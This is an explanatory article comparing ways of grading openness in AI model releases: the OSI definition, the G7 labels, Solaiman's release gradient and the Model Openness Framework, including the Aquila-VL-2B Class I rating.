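# Degrees of openness in AI releases: Solaiman's release gradient and the Model Openness Framework

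## What can be released with an AI model, and what the words for it mean

The openness of an AI model is the extent to which outsiders can obtain its parts, study them, change them and pass them on. Some companies keep a model on their own servers and sell access to its answers. Others publish files that anyone can download and run, and a few research groups release almost everything they used or produced in making the model. Developers have used "open" for releases that share very different amounts, so several groups now grade openness by degree rather than classing a model as open or not. The two best-known schemes are AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman's 2023 release gradient, which has six levels of access, and the Linux Foundation's 2024 Model Openness Framework, which has three classes. Several indexes also score models part by part. To understand these schemes, a reader needs to know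 what the parts of a model are and what a licence does.

### The parts of a model

A developer who trains a model starts with an architecture, which is a plan of the calculations the model will carry out, and a very large set of initially arbitrary numbers called weights, or parameters. Training code runs examples from the training data through the calculations, measures how far the output is from what the developer wants, and adjusts the weights slightly. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Separate inference code loads the finished weights and turns a user's input into output. Other parts include the code that cleaned and filtered the data, the evaluation data and evaluation code used to test the model, and the documentation. The documentation may include a technical report, a "model card" on the model's intended uses and limits, and a "data card" on each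 dataset. Any part that a developer could publish separately counts as a component.

The weights are the most important component for someone who wants to use the model. With them and enough hardware, a person can run the model without going through the developer, train it further for another task or language, and examine its inner workings (Basdevant, François and colleagues, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, 2024). The weights work only with the right architecture, so developers usually publish the architecture and inference code alongside them.

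Outside researchers can learn little from a model's weights about how it was developed. Without the training code or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), they cannot repeat the development or find where a bias came in. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, stresses this limitation in its discussion of weights-only releases. Basdevant and colleagues note that if some of the training data turn out to be fraudulent, there is no simple way to remove the influence of those data short of training the model again.

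With only the training code, a researcher can train a new model on other data and test how training choices affect the result, but can't reproduce the original model. People can search the training data for hate speech or skewed representation, but they can't rebuild the model from it without the code. Evaluation data and the exact test prompts let outsiders check the scores a developer reports. The prompts need to be exact because spacing, punctuation and capital letters can shift the results noticeably. Documentation contains only what the developer chose to write down.

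Some purposes need several components at once. Marda (2024) writes in *Technical Readout* that reproducible research might require a certain openness of code, data and weights together. The value of publishing one component therefore depends on which others the developer has published, and a count of components is a rough measure at best.

### Licences

What people may do with a file they have downloaded depends on its licence. An open licence lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute a component for any purpose; MIT and Apache 2.0, both written for software, are common examples. Other licences let people download the weights but restrict what they may do with them. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), Meta's licence for its Llama models limits commercial use above certain numbers of users, forbids using Llama to train competing models, and adds geographical and use-case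 restrictions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put use restrictions on early models but uses MIT for more recent ones. The neutral term "downloadable weights" covers weights released under any of these licences. Many people use "open weights" just as broadly, but in 2026 the G7 governments adopted the stricter meaning, downloadable weights under an open licence.

Even a genuinely open software licence fits a model poorly. Such licences mainly grant permissions under copyright, which protects works that people create. Program code is clearly such a work, but it is unsettled whether the numbers produced by a training run are. Michael Dolan, who heads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data at that point", with no copyrightable work in it. If Dolan is right, a copyright licence on weights grants a permission nobody needed, and leaves it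 unclear whether some other right, in a database or a trade secret, still restricts their use. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) adds that users may also wonder what rights they have over the model's outputs.

One remedy is to choose a licence for each kind of component. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, recommends open data licences for weights and datasets, Creative Commons licences for documentation, and software licences for code. Choosing among these is a lot to ask of engineers, and the foundation has also written a single licence, OpenMDW ("open model, data and weights"), that grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights over whatever the developer publishes under it. It does not require developers to publish any particular component. The chipmaker Nvidia adopted version 1.1 for several model families in 2026, and Dolan (*For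 Approval*, 2026) submitted that version to the OSI for review on 13 August. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that there was no compelling reason to prefer it to Apache 2.0. He sees the legal risk in custom licences, which have unfamiliar wording and elaborate lists of forbidden uses.

### Open source as a yes-or-no test

Software has had a settled test for being open source since the late 1990s. The OSI's Open Source Definition sets conditions on the licence and the form of the code, and a program must meet all of them to count as open source. The rule is all-or-nothing for convenience, so that users know at once that they have every freedom they need, as OSI board member Pamela Chestek put it at a public session reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024).

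The rule was hard to apply to AI because it requires developers of open-source software to supply the source code, meaning the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. Nobody had a clear answer to what that form is for a trained model. The OSI consulted on the question for over a year and released its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and if the developer supplies three things on open terms:

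- the parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The OSI applies the same test to weights released on their own. Weights under Apache 2.0 without training code or data information are therefore not "Open Source weights" by the OSI's definition, even though the licence is permissive.

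The contested choice was to accept a description of the training data in place of the data itself. The OSI defends this in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, partly on legal grounds. It argues that the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as medical records, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that volunteers who analysed existing systems rated the training and data-processing code as more important than the data for modifying a model. Critics were not persuaded. A developer wrote on the mailing list of Debian, a long-established free operating system maintained by volunteers: "No data, no trust. No data, no security. No data, no freedom" (2024). Whether the data is necessary depends largely on what "modifying" means. People can adjust a finished model using its weights and code, but they need the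 original training data to rebuild the model with some of that data changed.

The OSI's own documents differ slightly on what training data developers must provide. The definition requires a list of the publicly available training data and where to obtain it, while the FAQ goes further and requires all data that can legally be shared.

Developers can still call a model open source when it fails the test. Openwashing is the practice of calling a model open or open source when its licence or missing components do not support the claim. *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D* (Osborne, 2025) gives the example of licences that fall short of the Open Source Definition. On missing components, the Open Source Initiative complains in its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) that many people still say "open source AI" when they mean only the weights.

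The label also has legal value. The European Union's AI Act excuses providers of some models from documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, with information on architecture and usage. As Baker (2026) quotes them in *Europe and Open Source AI*, these conditions don't require training code or training data, so a model could meet them and still fail the OSI's test. Baker, a co-founder of the Mozilla project, wants a European body to check claims to the exemption against published criteria, whereas Chestek, at least for software, counted on public shaming.

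### The case for degrees

The OSI's volunteers tested the draft definition on real models, and their results are a fair argument for a finer scale than yes or no. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed if their developers had changed the legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, unsuitable terms or both. (The OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models.) A yes-or-no test gives BLOOM and Grok the same answer, but a researcher choosing between them would want to know that BLOOM probably needed only a change of licence to pass.

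The underlying reason, according to Basdevant and colleagues, is that it is unclear what counts as a model's source. In ordinary software, the source code, the compiler that translates it and the finished program are clearly distinct, and the source code is what one needs. With a model, data, code and weights all shape the behaviour, and any of them, or some combination, might be called the source. Developers can also publish them in almost any combination. Describing a release component by component preserves this information, which a single verdict on openness would lose.

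Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), rejected talk of a spectrum in 2025 and called open source a "binary gate threshold". Maffulli argued that the operating system families Linux and BSD have quite different licences but both pass. But a threshold can coexist with a scale, as a pass mark does with grades. The OSI has combined the two in a checklist for reviewers. The checklist takes its list of components from the Model Openness Framework, marks some as required and others (including the model card and the evaluation data) as optional, and describes the requirements as a threshold set on the framework's range of classes.

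On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held a meeting known as the Columbia Convening. In Marda's summary, its more than 40 participants distinguished three approaches to openness: gradients, on which a system is more or less open; criteria scores, such as "7 out of 9"; and binary tests. The gradients included Solaiman's work, the scores included Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 indicators, and the binary tests included the OSI's definition, then still in preparation. Basdevant and colleagues record that the research group EleutherAI had already objected to scoring, arguing that a score can turn transparency into a goal of its own, when it ought to serve other ends such as accountability.

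The sorting is useful, but its categories overlap. Basdevant and colleagues list the Model Openness Framework as a binary approach and, in the same entry, describe it as a three-tiered ranking. Both descriptions are defensible, because a model either meets the requirements of a class or doesn't, and the three classes are ranked.

### The G7 labels

On 29 May 2026 in Paris, the digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a similar scale with fewer components. Their *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* defines four labels, all of which apply only to AI that the developer releases free of charge.

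| Label | Licence | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by commercial, geographical or use-case limits | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Required | Required | Required in full, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; the developer must then supply data information |
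| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Required | Required | Required in full, without exception |

The glossary defines an open-source licence as one that permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution without restrictions. Deployment code is the code needed to run the AI or make it work with standard inference software. Training code includes data processing and filtering, all training settings, validation and testing code, supporting libraries and the specification of the architecture. Data information must include a complete description of all the training data, shareable or not, and lists of the data others can obtain, including for a fee, and where to get it.

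Each label is a set of yes-or-no conditions, and the spectrum comes from ranking the sets. The ministers state that the openness of an AI "is not binary", yet a model without an open-source licence can receive only the lowest label, "Weights Available". A developer who published weights, all the code and all the data under a non-commercial licence would receive the same label as one who published only weights and deployment code. Documentation such as a model card does not count towards any label. The ministers place a release of bare weights under a restrictive licence at the low end of their spectrum, but it does not strictly qualify for any label, because even the lowest requires deployment code. They concede that the typology is not exhaustive. They also ask anyone who calls an AI "open" to state, as a minimum, which components are available and whether restrictions apply, which would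 describe many of the releases that fall between labels.

The document is a "non-binding reference" that does not change national or international rules. It only encourages G7 members to adopt the typology. In their declaration of the same day, the G7 ministers endorsed the Vision as a way to greater clarity and thanked the OSI for its help.

According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), OSI staff worked with the G7 for three months, drafted parts of the text and took part in the negotiations. The OSI's new executive director, Duane O'Brien, welcomed the result. The document describes a spectrum, but it keeps the OSI's threshold as the boundary between "Open Weights" and "Open Source AI". The OSI reads the G7's condition on data as narrower than its own, because the G7 excuses a developer from publishing data only where publication is impossible.

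Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, surveyed 68 prominent models and classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available and 20 as Open Weights. None reached either of the open-source labels. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* therefore argues that the G7 has in effect replaced the term "open source AI" with "open weights", and that this may be for the best, since "open source" can go back to describing code. The survey found no open-source models partly because O'Grady left out OLMo and Pythia, whose developers publish data, code and weights, on the grounds that they were not competitive with the models included.

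In July 2026, Baker still expected the definition of open-source AI to keep changing until more people had experience building and deploying such systems. Baker advised the European Union in the meantime to make the OSI's definition the minimum for public funding, and to give more money and computing time to projects in the higher classes of the Model Openness Framework.

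## Solaiman's gradient: six levels of access to a system

Irene Solaiman's release gradient grew out of OpenAI's decision in 2019 about how to release GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. When it announced GPT-2 in February, it released only the smallest version, fearing that people would use the others to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, called this a staged release. OpenAI wanted to learn from each smaller model before deciding whether to release the next.

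OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to larger versions of GPT-2, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, and they studied disinformation, extremist use, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums, where they found talk of misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code. They could not rule out less visible efforts by governments or sophisticated criminals. OpenAI did not fully control how long the delay could keep such models from the public, because students outside the company replicated GPT-2 and one group published a similar model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) later described the staging as an attempt to buy time. It proposed that outside auditors examine models during such a period and that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so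 auditors would have less reason to fear losing their access over an unflattering finding.

By February 2023 Solaiman had moved to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) extended the single case into a general scheme, based on generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. The scheme was meant to help developers decide how to release a system, meaning a model plus the components around it, such as an interface and content filters.

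### The six levels

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most, read announcements and see selected outputs | Everything, including whether anyone knows the system exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | More at each stage, such as using a larger version | The timing and content of each stage | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
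| Hosted | Enter prompts in the developer's interface and receive outputs | The model, its filters and each user's access | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Query the model from their own programs and sometimes train it further | The same, with limits on the number of requests and records of activity | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run, examine and alter the model on their own hardware | The components not released, but very little of what people do with the model | OPT-175B (Meta) |
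| Fully open | All of that, and also inspect and reuse the training data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. It gives researchers more access than a chat window, which allows little beyond typing a prompt and reading the answer. EleutherAI, for instance, used its testing software on OpenAI's API to work out the parameter counts of GPT-3 models. Developers can also move a system along the gradient. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service and added an API seven months later.

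Developers lose the most control when they make a model's weights downloadable, because people can then disable content filters without the developer seeing. But a download is of little use to someone without the hardware to run the model, a problem Solaiman noted in 2023 and returned to in 2025. For a system to count as "fully open", every component must be available, but only basic documentation is required.

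### What developers release, and what they trade

Solaiman divides the things a developer might release into three overlapping groups:

- **The model itself**, which covers the weights and any ability to query, adapt or examine the model.
- **Components for risk analysis**, such as the training data, the results of evaluations, and information about the people whose feedback helped to adapt the model. Developers may withhold these to protect privacy, consent or intellectual property.
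- **Components for replication**, such as the training code, the settings used in training and a technical paper. Developers may withhold these because of competition or possible misuse.

The groups overlap: Solaiman lists the training data under risk analysis, for example, but replication requires it too.

The gradient's central trade-off applies to all three groups. As a system becomes more open, more people can audit and study it, and a few rich companies have less power over how the technology develops. But the developer also becomes less able to stop misuse. A company can block an abusive user from a model it runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot take back the copies people have made.

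This is a tendency, with exceptions at both ends of the gradient. Attackers can exploit some models through queries alone, so closing a system does not make it safe. Publishing a dataset does not guarantee that it will be audited, because the largest datasets are hard to analyse and few tools exist to help.

A leak can also make a system more open than its developer intended. In 2022 the company Stability AI began a staged release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by offering a hosted version before the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Solaiman concludes that a staged release needs safety measures and protection against leaks from the start. Twelve days was also a short time to study the system's social effects, since Solaiman estimates that serious research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

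### Problems with the order

"Gradual or staged" does not really belong on the same scale as the other five levels, because it describes a release schedule, while they describe what outsiders have at a given moment. Staged release sits below hosted access, yet in May 2019 anyone could download two versions of GPT-2, which is more than Midjourney's users could do with its hosted model. The largest GPT-2 was at that time closed to everyone except OpenAI's partners. Classifying each model size separately at each date would put every version at one of the other five levels and leave the staged level empty.

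The same difficulty arises with newer releases. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported on 27 July that the weights were out. K3 was therefore a staged release for eleven days and has been downloadable since. Solaiman places systems by their original release method, so K3 would stay at "staged" permanently, as GPT-2 does.

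Solaiman treats gating, where the developer chooses who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. A model that only approved researchers may download therefore ranks as more open than an API that anyone may use. The ranking reflects what each user can do but does not account for how many people can do it. In practice, gated downloads tend to spread because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this sharing. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier.

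The levels from hosted to downloadable measure how much access outsiders have to the model. The last step, from downloadable to fully open, adds other components, such as the training data, and so measures completeness, which the Model Openness Framework assesses separately. A developer who published all its data and training code but kept the weights on a server would have no obvious place on the gradient. Licences do not affect the level, so BLOOM counts as fully open although its licence forbids certain uses.

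Merging the two measures puts many models on one level. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable releases, using "open" to mean downloadable weights, and finds that none includes the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. So none of the sixteen could be fully open, and the gradient does not distinguish among them. At least one model does reach the top level. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, describes a Swiss national model whose makers released the weights, data and training code.

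Solaiman anticipated part of this criticism. She warns that the gradient "does not fully capture the nuance of the many components and details" of a release, and notes that it places systems by their initial release, so GPT-2 might count as downloadable today. These caveats are a good enough answer for the paper's own purpose, because a company choosing between an API and a download can still use the gradient to see what it would give up. They are a weaker answer when the levels are used to rank finished models.

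### Size and openness, then and now

Solaiman also used the levels to chart how release practices had changed. Most language models with fewer than six billion parameters were towards the open end of the gradient, while larger ones, especially those from big companies, tended to be closed. Restrictions became more common after GPT-2's staged release, and the number of closed systems of all types rose sharply after 2021. Google and DeepMind most often kept systems fully closed, while OpenAI usually allowed restricted access. The most open systems came from smaller groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI.

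The pattern has two plausible explanations, and the charts are not enough to tell which is right. Developers may have held back larger models because they posed greater risks. Or the largest models may have been closed because only large companies could afford to build them, and those companies had commercial reasons to keep them closed. The charts cover only prominent base models, and Solaiman does not present them as exhaustive.

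Size no longer predicts closure in this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives the model 2.8 trillion parameters, 16 times as many as OPT-175B, and anyone can download them. K3 is not an isolated case:

- Alibaba decided in July 2026 to release the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, after keeping its predecessor closed in May, as Willison noted.
- DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each have 1.6 trillion, according to Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*.
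- The French company Mistral published the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Parameter counts exaggerate the change somewhat. K3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, so its 2.8 trillion parameters do not mean 16 times the computation of OPT-175B. Very large models can no longer be assumed to be closed, but the most capable models still tend to be. In the index that Mozilla cites for 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla puts the lag between the two groups at a little over four months.

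Moonshot AI calls K3 "open-weight", but its licence sets conditions on large businesses. A company that sells access to models as a service and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt. Such a licence would fall under "Weights Available AI" in the G7 typology, but Solaiman's gradient has no way to record these conditions.

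### From availability to accessibility

Solaiman revised the approach in 2025. In a talk that May, Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, admitted to not having thought through in 2023 how widely people would build downloadable models, especially small ones, into other products. The fuller argument is in a paper from February. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish availability, which is whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, which is whether people can in practice use it. The 2023 levels describe availability. Accessibility depends on three further things:

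- **Resourcing** is the hardware and money that people need to run, store or adapt a component.
- **Technical usability** is how much skill it takes, and whether there is an interface, an API or good supporting software. It also includes licence terms and restrictions by age or country.
- **Utility** is what people can get out of it, given for example the languages the model handles, the length of text it accepts and whether it can take images.

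The paper compares four models that were at the top of a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025, two with downloadable weights and two without. The hardware figures below are rough estimates that leave out servers, electricity and staff. GPUs are the processors that run large models, the H100 and H200 are Nvidia GPUs, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Weights | GPUs needed to host it | Cost of the GPUs | API price per million tokens (input / output) |
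|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Downloadable | 8 H100s at reduced numerical precision; 12 at original precision with the longest inputs | $200,000 to $300,000 | $5 / $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Downloadable | 8 H200s | $256,000 | $0.27 / $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Withheld | Cannot be self-hosted | None for the user | $10 / $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Withheld | Cannot be self-hosted | None for the user | $3 / $15 |

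Renting GPUs does not remove the barrier, because by the paper's calculation, running Llama continuously on eight of them would cost $1,584 a day, or about $578,000 a year. Most people who wanted to use Llama would therefore have paid another company to run it. At the listed prices, whether a model's weights were downloadable did not reliably indicate what a user would pay. Using Llama this way cost slightly more than using Claude, whose weights nobody outside Anthropic could obtain, while DeepSeek v3 was far cheaper than either closed model.

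The four models differed less on the other two measures. All had a ready-made interface and an API, though Llama's API came only from third parties. DeepSeek v3 handled about 70 languages and Llama eight, and only the two closed models accepted images. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that similar considerations apply to open and closed models. That is fair for ordinary users, but the comparison understates what researchers gain from having the weights. Solaiman and colleagues list all four models as ones people can fine-tune, or train further for a particular task. But someone with the weights can do this without restriction, while an API customer can make only the changes the company permits.

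Prices and hardware have changed since early 2025, but very large models still need very large machines. The K3 files that Willison describes take up 1.56 terabytes. The eight H200s recommended for DeepSeek v3 have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, too little even to load K3 in full. Download figures fit this picture. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Hugging Face study found that models with under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those with over 100 billion for only 1%. (Downloads undercount the use of large models, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.)

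A closed model with a simple interface can therefore reach far more people than one whose weights are free to download. At the talk, Solaiman asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves with Python, a programming language. Far fewer had hosted one, even though the audience had a professional interest in AI. ChatGPT's simple interface likewise opened language models to people with no technical background.

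Some of those people mean harm. Solaiman cites the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 after using ChatGPT to work on the plan, and blames the ease of use rather than the model itself. The case shows that attackers can still use a system whose release is closed, but not that this one would have failed without it. Solaiman and colleagues had already warned in OpenAI's 2019 report that easy interfaces could let unskilled people misuse language models, and compared the danger to an app for making deepfakes.

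The original trade-off remains when a system reaches more people. A company that hosts a model can monitor requests, limit them and close accounts, but it has to do this across millions of queries a day, including in some languages for which it has few monitors. Filters that are too strict also drive away legitimate users. The company cannot monitor people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, although they need the hardware and skill to do so. Availability therefore largely determines which controls a developer can use, while accessibility affects how many people the developer has to control.

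The 2025 paper offers no new levels or scores to replace the old ones, and they would be hard to devise because accessibility depends on the user as well as the release. A university department may be unable to run a model that a well-funded laboratory can. Accessibility can also change without any action by the developer, for instance when another company offers a downloadable model through a cheap API or a chat window. Moonshot's licence affects this kind of access to K3, because it requires the large hosting companies that could bring the model to people without their own hardware to get Moonshot's permission.

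## The Model Openness Framework: three classes built from 17 components

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) classifies a model by which components its developer has published and whether each has an open licence. A licence can therefore determine a model's class, whereas Solaiman's gradient does not consider licences. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework in *The Model Openness Framework*, a paper from the Generative AI Commons, an open-membership group within LF AI & Data.

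### Completeness and openness

White and colleagues call these two checks "completeness" and "openness". Completeness, a term from open science, is how many of a model's components the developer has published, so it comes in degrees. Openness is only about licences. They separate the two because a developer who calls a model open might mean that its licence is permissive, that anyone can download it, that datasets come with it, or that its documentation is thorough.

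In the slides for a May 2026 talk, Arnaud Le Hors, an IBM engineer who co-chairs the Generative AI Commons, calls openness a "binary property" of each component (Le Hors, *MOT*, 2026). White and colleagues likewise warn readers not to mistake their classes for "a gradient measure of openness", citing Solaiman's paper as an example of one. A model in the highest class is more complete than one in the lowest but not more open, because both have open licences on the components that people need to use them.

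The Model Openness Framework is not always consistent about this. It also says that its procedure finds a model's "location on the spectrum", and that the Model Openness Tool (MOT), the website that applies the framework, produces an "openness score" reflecting how far a model fulfils each criterion. The score is only the class number, from 1 to 3, and a model gets no credit for meeting most of a class's requirements. Brockmeier (2026), in *MOT*, a report for the Linux news site LWN on Le Hors's talk, also describes the tool as a way to learn "to what degree a model is (or is not) open". Such wording can mislead, because it suggests that a model with no class must have fewer published components than a model in Class III.

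### The components and classes

LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) restates the paper as a list of requirements. Each class includes everything in the classes below it.

| Class | Components added | What they let a user do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture; final weights; technical report or research paper; evaluation results; model card; data card; sample outputs (optional) | Use, modify and redistribute the model without restriction; build a product or service; fine-tune it |
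| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code; inference code; evaluation code; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand how the developer trained the model; check its benchmark claims; make it run more efficiently |
| I, Open Science | Research paper; datasets; data preprocessing code; intermediate checkpoints and training logs; metadata (optional) | Audit the whole development process; reproduce a similar model; explore the data |

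Class I requires 15 of the 17 components. Developers don't have to release these as 15 separate files. They may put the evaluation results in the technical report and the data card in the model card. Some accounts give a total of 16 components because they list the weights once, whereas the specification lists final weights and intermediate checkpoints separately. Le Hors's slides also list the weights once, but include a configuration file, for a total of 17.

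Class III requires documentation but not code for running the model, whereas the G7 labels require the code but not the documentation. If a developer published weights and deployment code under Apache 2.0 without a data card, the model would be "Open Weights AI" under the G7 labels and unclassified under the MOF.

The classes record whether a component exists but include few tests of its quality. The specification recommends that a model card cover intended uses, risks and evaluation, but its only requirement for the card's text is an open licence. Le Hors's slides define completeness more ambitiously, as documentation thorough enough for people to use each component without further resources, which a Class III badge does not guarantee.

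### Which licences count

Code must have an OSI-approved licence. For other components, LF AI & Data recommends open licences by type but does not require them, so weights may carry a software licence such as MIT. A component with no licence does not count as open. According to figures White and colleagues cite, about 65% of models on Hugging Face had no licence.

Class I makes an exception for training data. The developer must provide the datasets, but may do so under any licence or none, even if the data are under copyright. A developer who collects text from millions of web pages does not own it and usually cannot license it to others, so requiring an open licence would keep many models out of Class I even if their developers were willing to share everything. As a result, people can inspect the data behind a Class I model but may have no right to reuse them.

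The framework's promoters describe this rule inconsistently. In their list of limitations, White and colleagues write that the MOF requires an open licence for data, and Le Hors's slides state that every component must have one. The specification, which sets the formal requirements, however, includes the exception.

### How a model gets its class

White and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The developer lists everything that went into making the model, with versions, locations and licences.
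2. The developer matches each item to one of the framework's components.
3. The developer checks that each component has an acceptable licence.
4. The model gets the highest class for which every required component is present and passes the licence check.
5. The developer writes a configuration file recording the components and their licences, by hand or with the MOT.
6. The developer declares the class. No central authority assigns it.
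7. The MOT supplies a badge for the model's web page, and anyone who thinks the claim is wrong can file a dispute.

The licence check is ambiguous. White and colleagues write that a model with incompatible licences "cannot be classified", which could mean that a restrictive licence on any component, even an inessential one, rules out every class. If so, developers could improve their result by withdrawing the restricted component. The step after the licence check suggests a milder reading, in which a restricted component counts as missing and the model can still qualify for a class that does not need it. The configuration file supports this reading, because developers are instructed to leave out any component without an open licence.

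A model's class can depend heavily on which component has a restriction. Suppose a laboratory publishes all 15 required components of a hypothetical model called Heron. Fourteen have open licences, but the licence on the final weights forbids military use. Heron doesn't qualify for any class, because every class requires openly licensed final weights. Another hypothetical model, Wren, qualifies for Class III with only the six components that class requires, all under open licences. If the restriction were on Heron's training code instead of its weights, Heron would be in Class III on the milder reading. If it were only on the training data, Heron would be in Class I.

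The result makes sense for a company choosing a model to build on, because it can use Wren for anything but would have to check every use of Heron. A researcher trying to trace a bias to its source, however, would learn far more from Heron. The MOT's page for each model shows which components have valid licences, which have invalid licences and which were not released. Researchers need this list because they would choose the wrong model if they went by class alone.

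### The first Class I model

LF AI & Data announced that Aquila-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, was the first to earn Class I. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) developed it. BAAI's model card displays the Class I badge and links to the model's record in the MOT.

BAAI did not train the whole model from scratch. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinity-MM*, describe three parts: a language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, an image-processing model called SigLIP, and a small connecting network that turns image features into a form the language model can use. LF AI & Data's announcement identifies the language model as Qwen-2.5-1.5B. BAAI trained the combination in four stages:

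- In the first stage, it trained only the connecting network, on 10 million captioned images.
- In the second, it trained all three parts on 24.4 million examples of general tasks such as reading charts and solving mathematics problems, raising the image resolution in three steps.
- In the third, it used 6 million examples selected for quality.
- In the fourth, it used 3 million examples, including some written by GPT-4 and some by openly available models.

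BAAI published the Infinity-MM training dataset and a technical report. In November 2024 it added intermediate checkpoints from its own training stages. LF AI & Data says the training code is also available.

The gap is in what came before BAAI's training. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says the pre-training dataset contained 18 trillion tokens and describes in general terms how the company filtered it, added synthetic text and reduced the share of e-commerce and social media text. Alibaba released the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, but not the full dataset. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, lists Qwen2.5-1.5B among models whose developers have not released the complete training data or recipe.

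The MOF requires developers to provide the datasets used to develop the model, including data used for "any form of model training including pre-training". Aquila-VL-2B's language abilities began with Qwen's pre-training, and the data used for that are not public. Read literally, the rules therefore do not support a Class I rating for Aquila-VL-2B. The wording is the same in the October 2024 version of the paper and the December specification, so this conclusion holds whichever applied.

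There is a case for the rating if "the model" means only what BAAI added, because BAAI published the main things that Class I requires for that part. LF AI & Data clearly expected derived models to be included, since the configuration file has an "origin" field for the base model's name, and it places model provenance outside the framework's scope. But no rule limits the dataset requirement to what a developer added, and this narrow reading makes Class I less useful. A researcher could repeat BAAI's four stages starting from Qwen's weights, but could not audit the language model's development from the beginning, although end-to-end auditing is one of the uses listed for Class I.

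The MOT's evaluation method helps explain how such a rating can arise. According to LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, the guide to the software, the evaluation establishes whether a component is included, which licence it has and whether that licence is open. A developer can truthfully answer that datasets are included even if they cover only the later stages of training.

Licences, by contrast, do carry over from a base model. White and colleagues object to developers who fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and release the result under Apache 2.0, which they say the law does not permit. Missing data did not disqualify BAAI's model, but it might not have qualified for any class if BAAI had built it on the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released under its own research licence. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a rival index, states that limited disclosure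 by the base model's developer may limit a derived model's score.

LF AI & Data could settle the matter with a rule that either requires the base model's data for Class I or lets a derived model show two classes, one for the base and one for the later training. The choice would affect funding if governments followed Baker's advice to give more money to projects in the higher classes.

### Adoption

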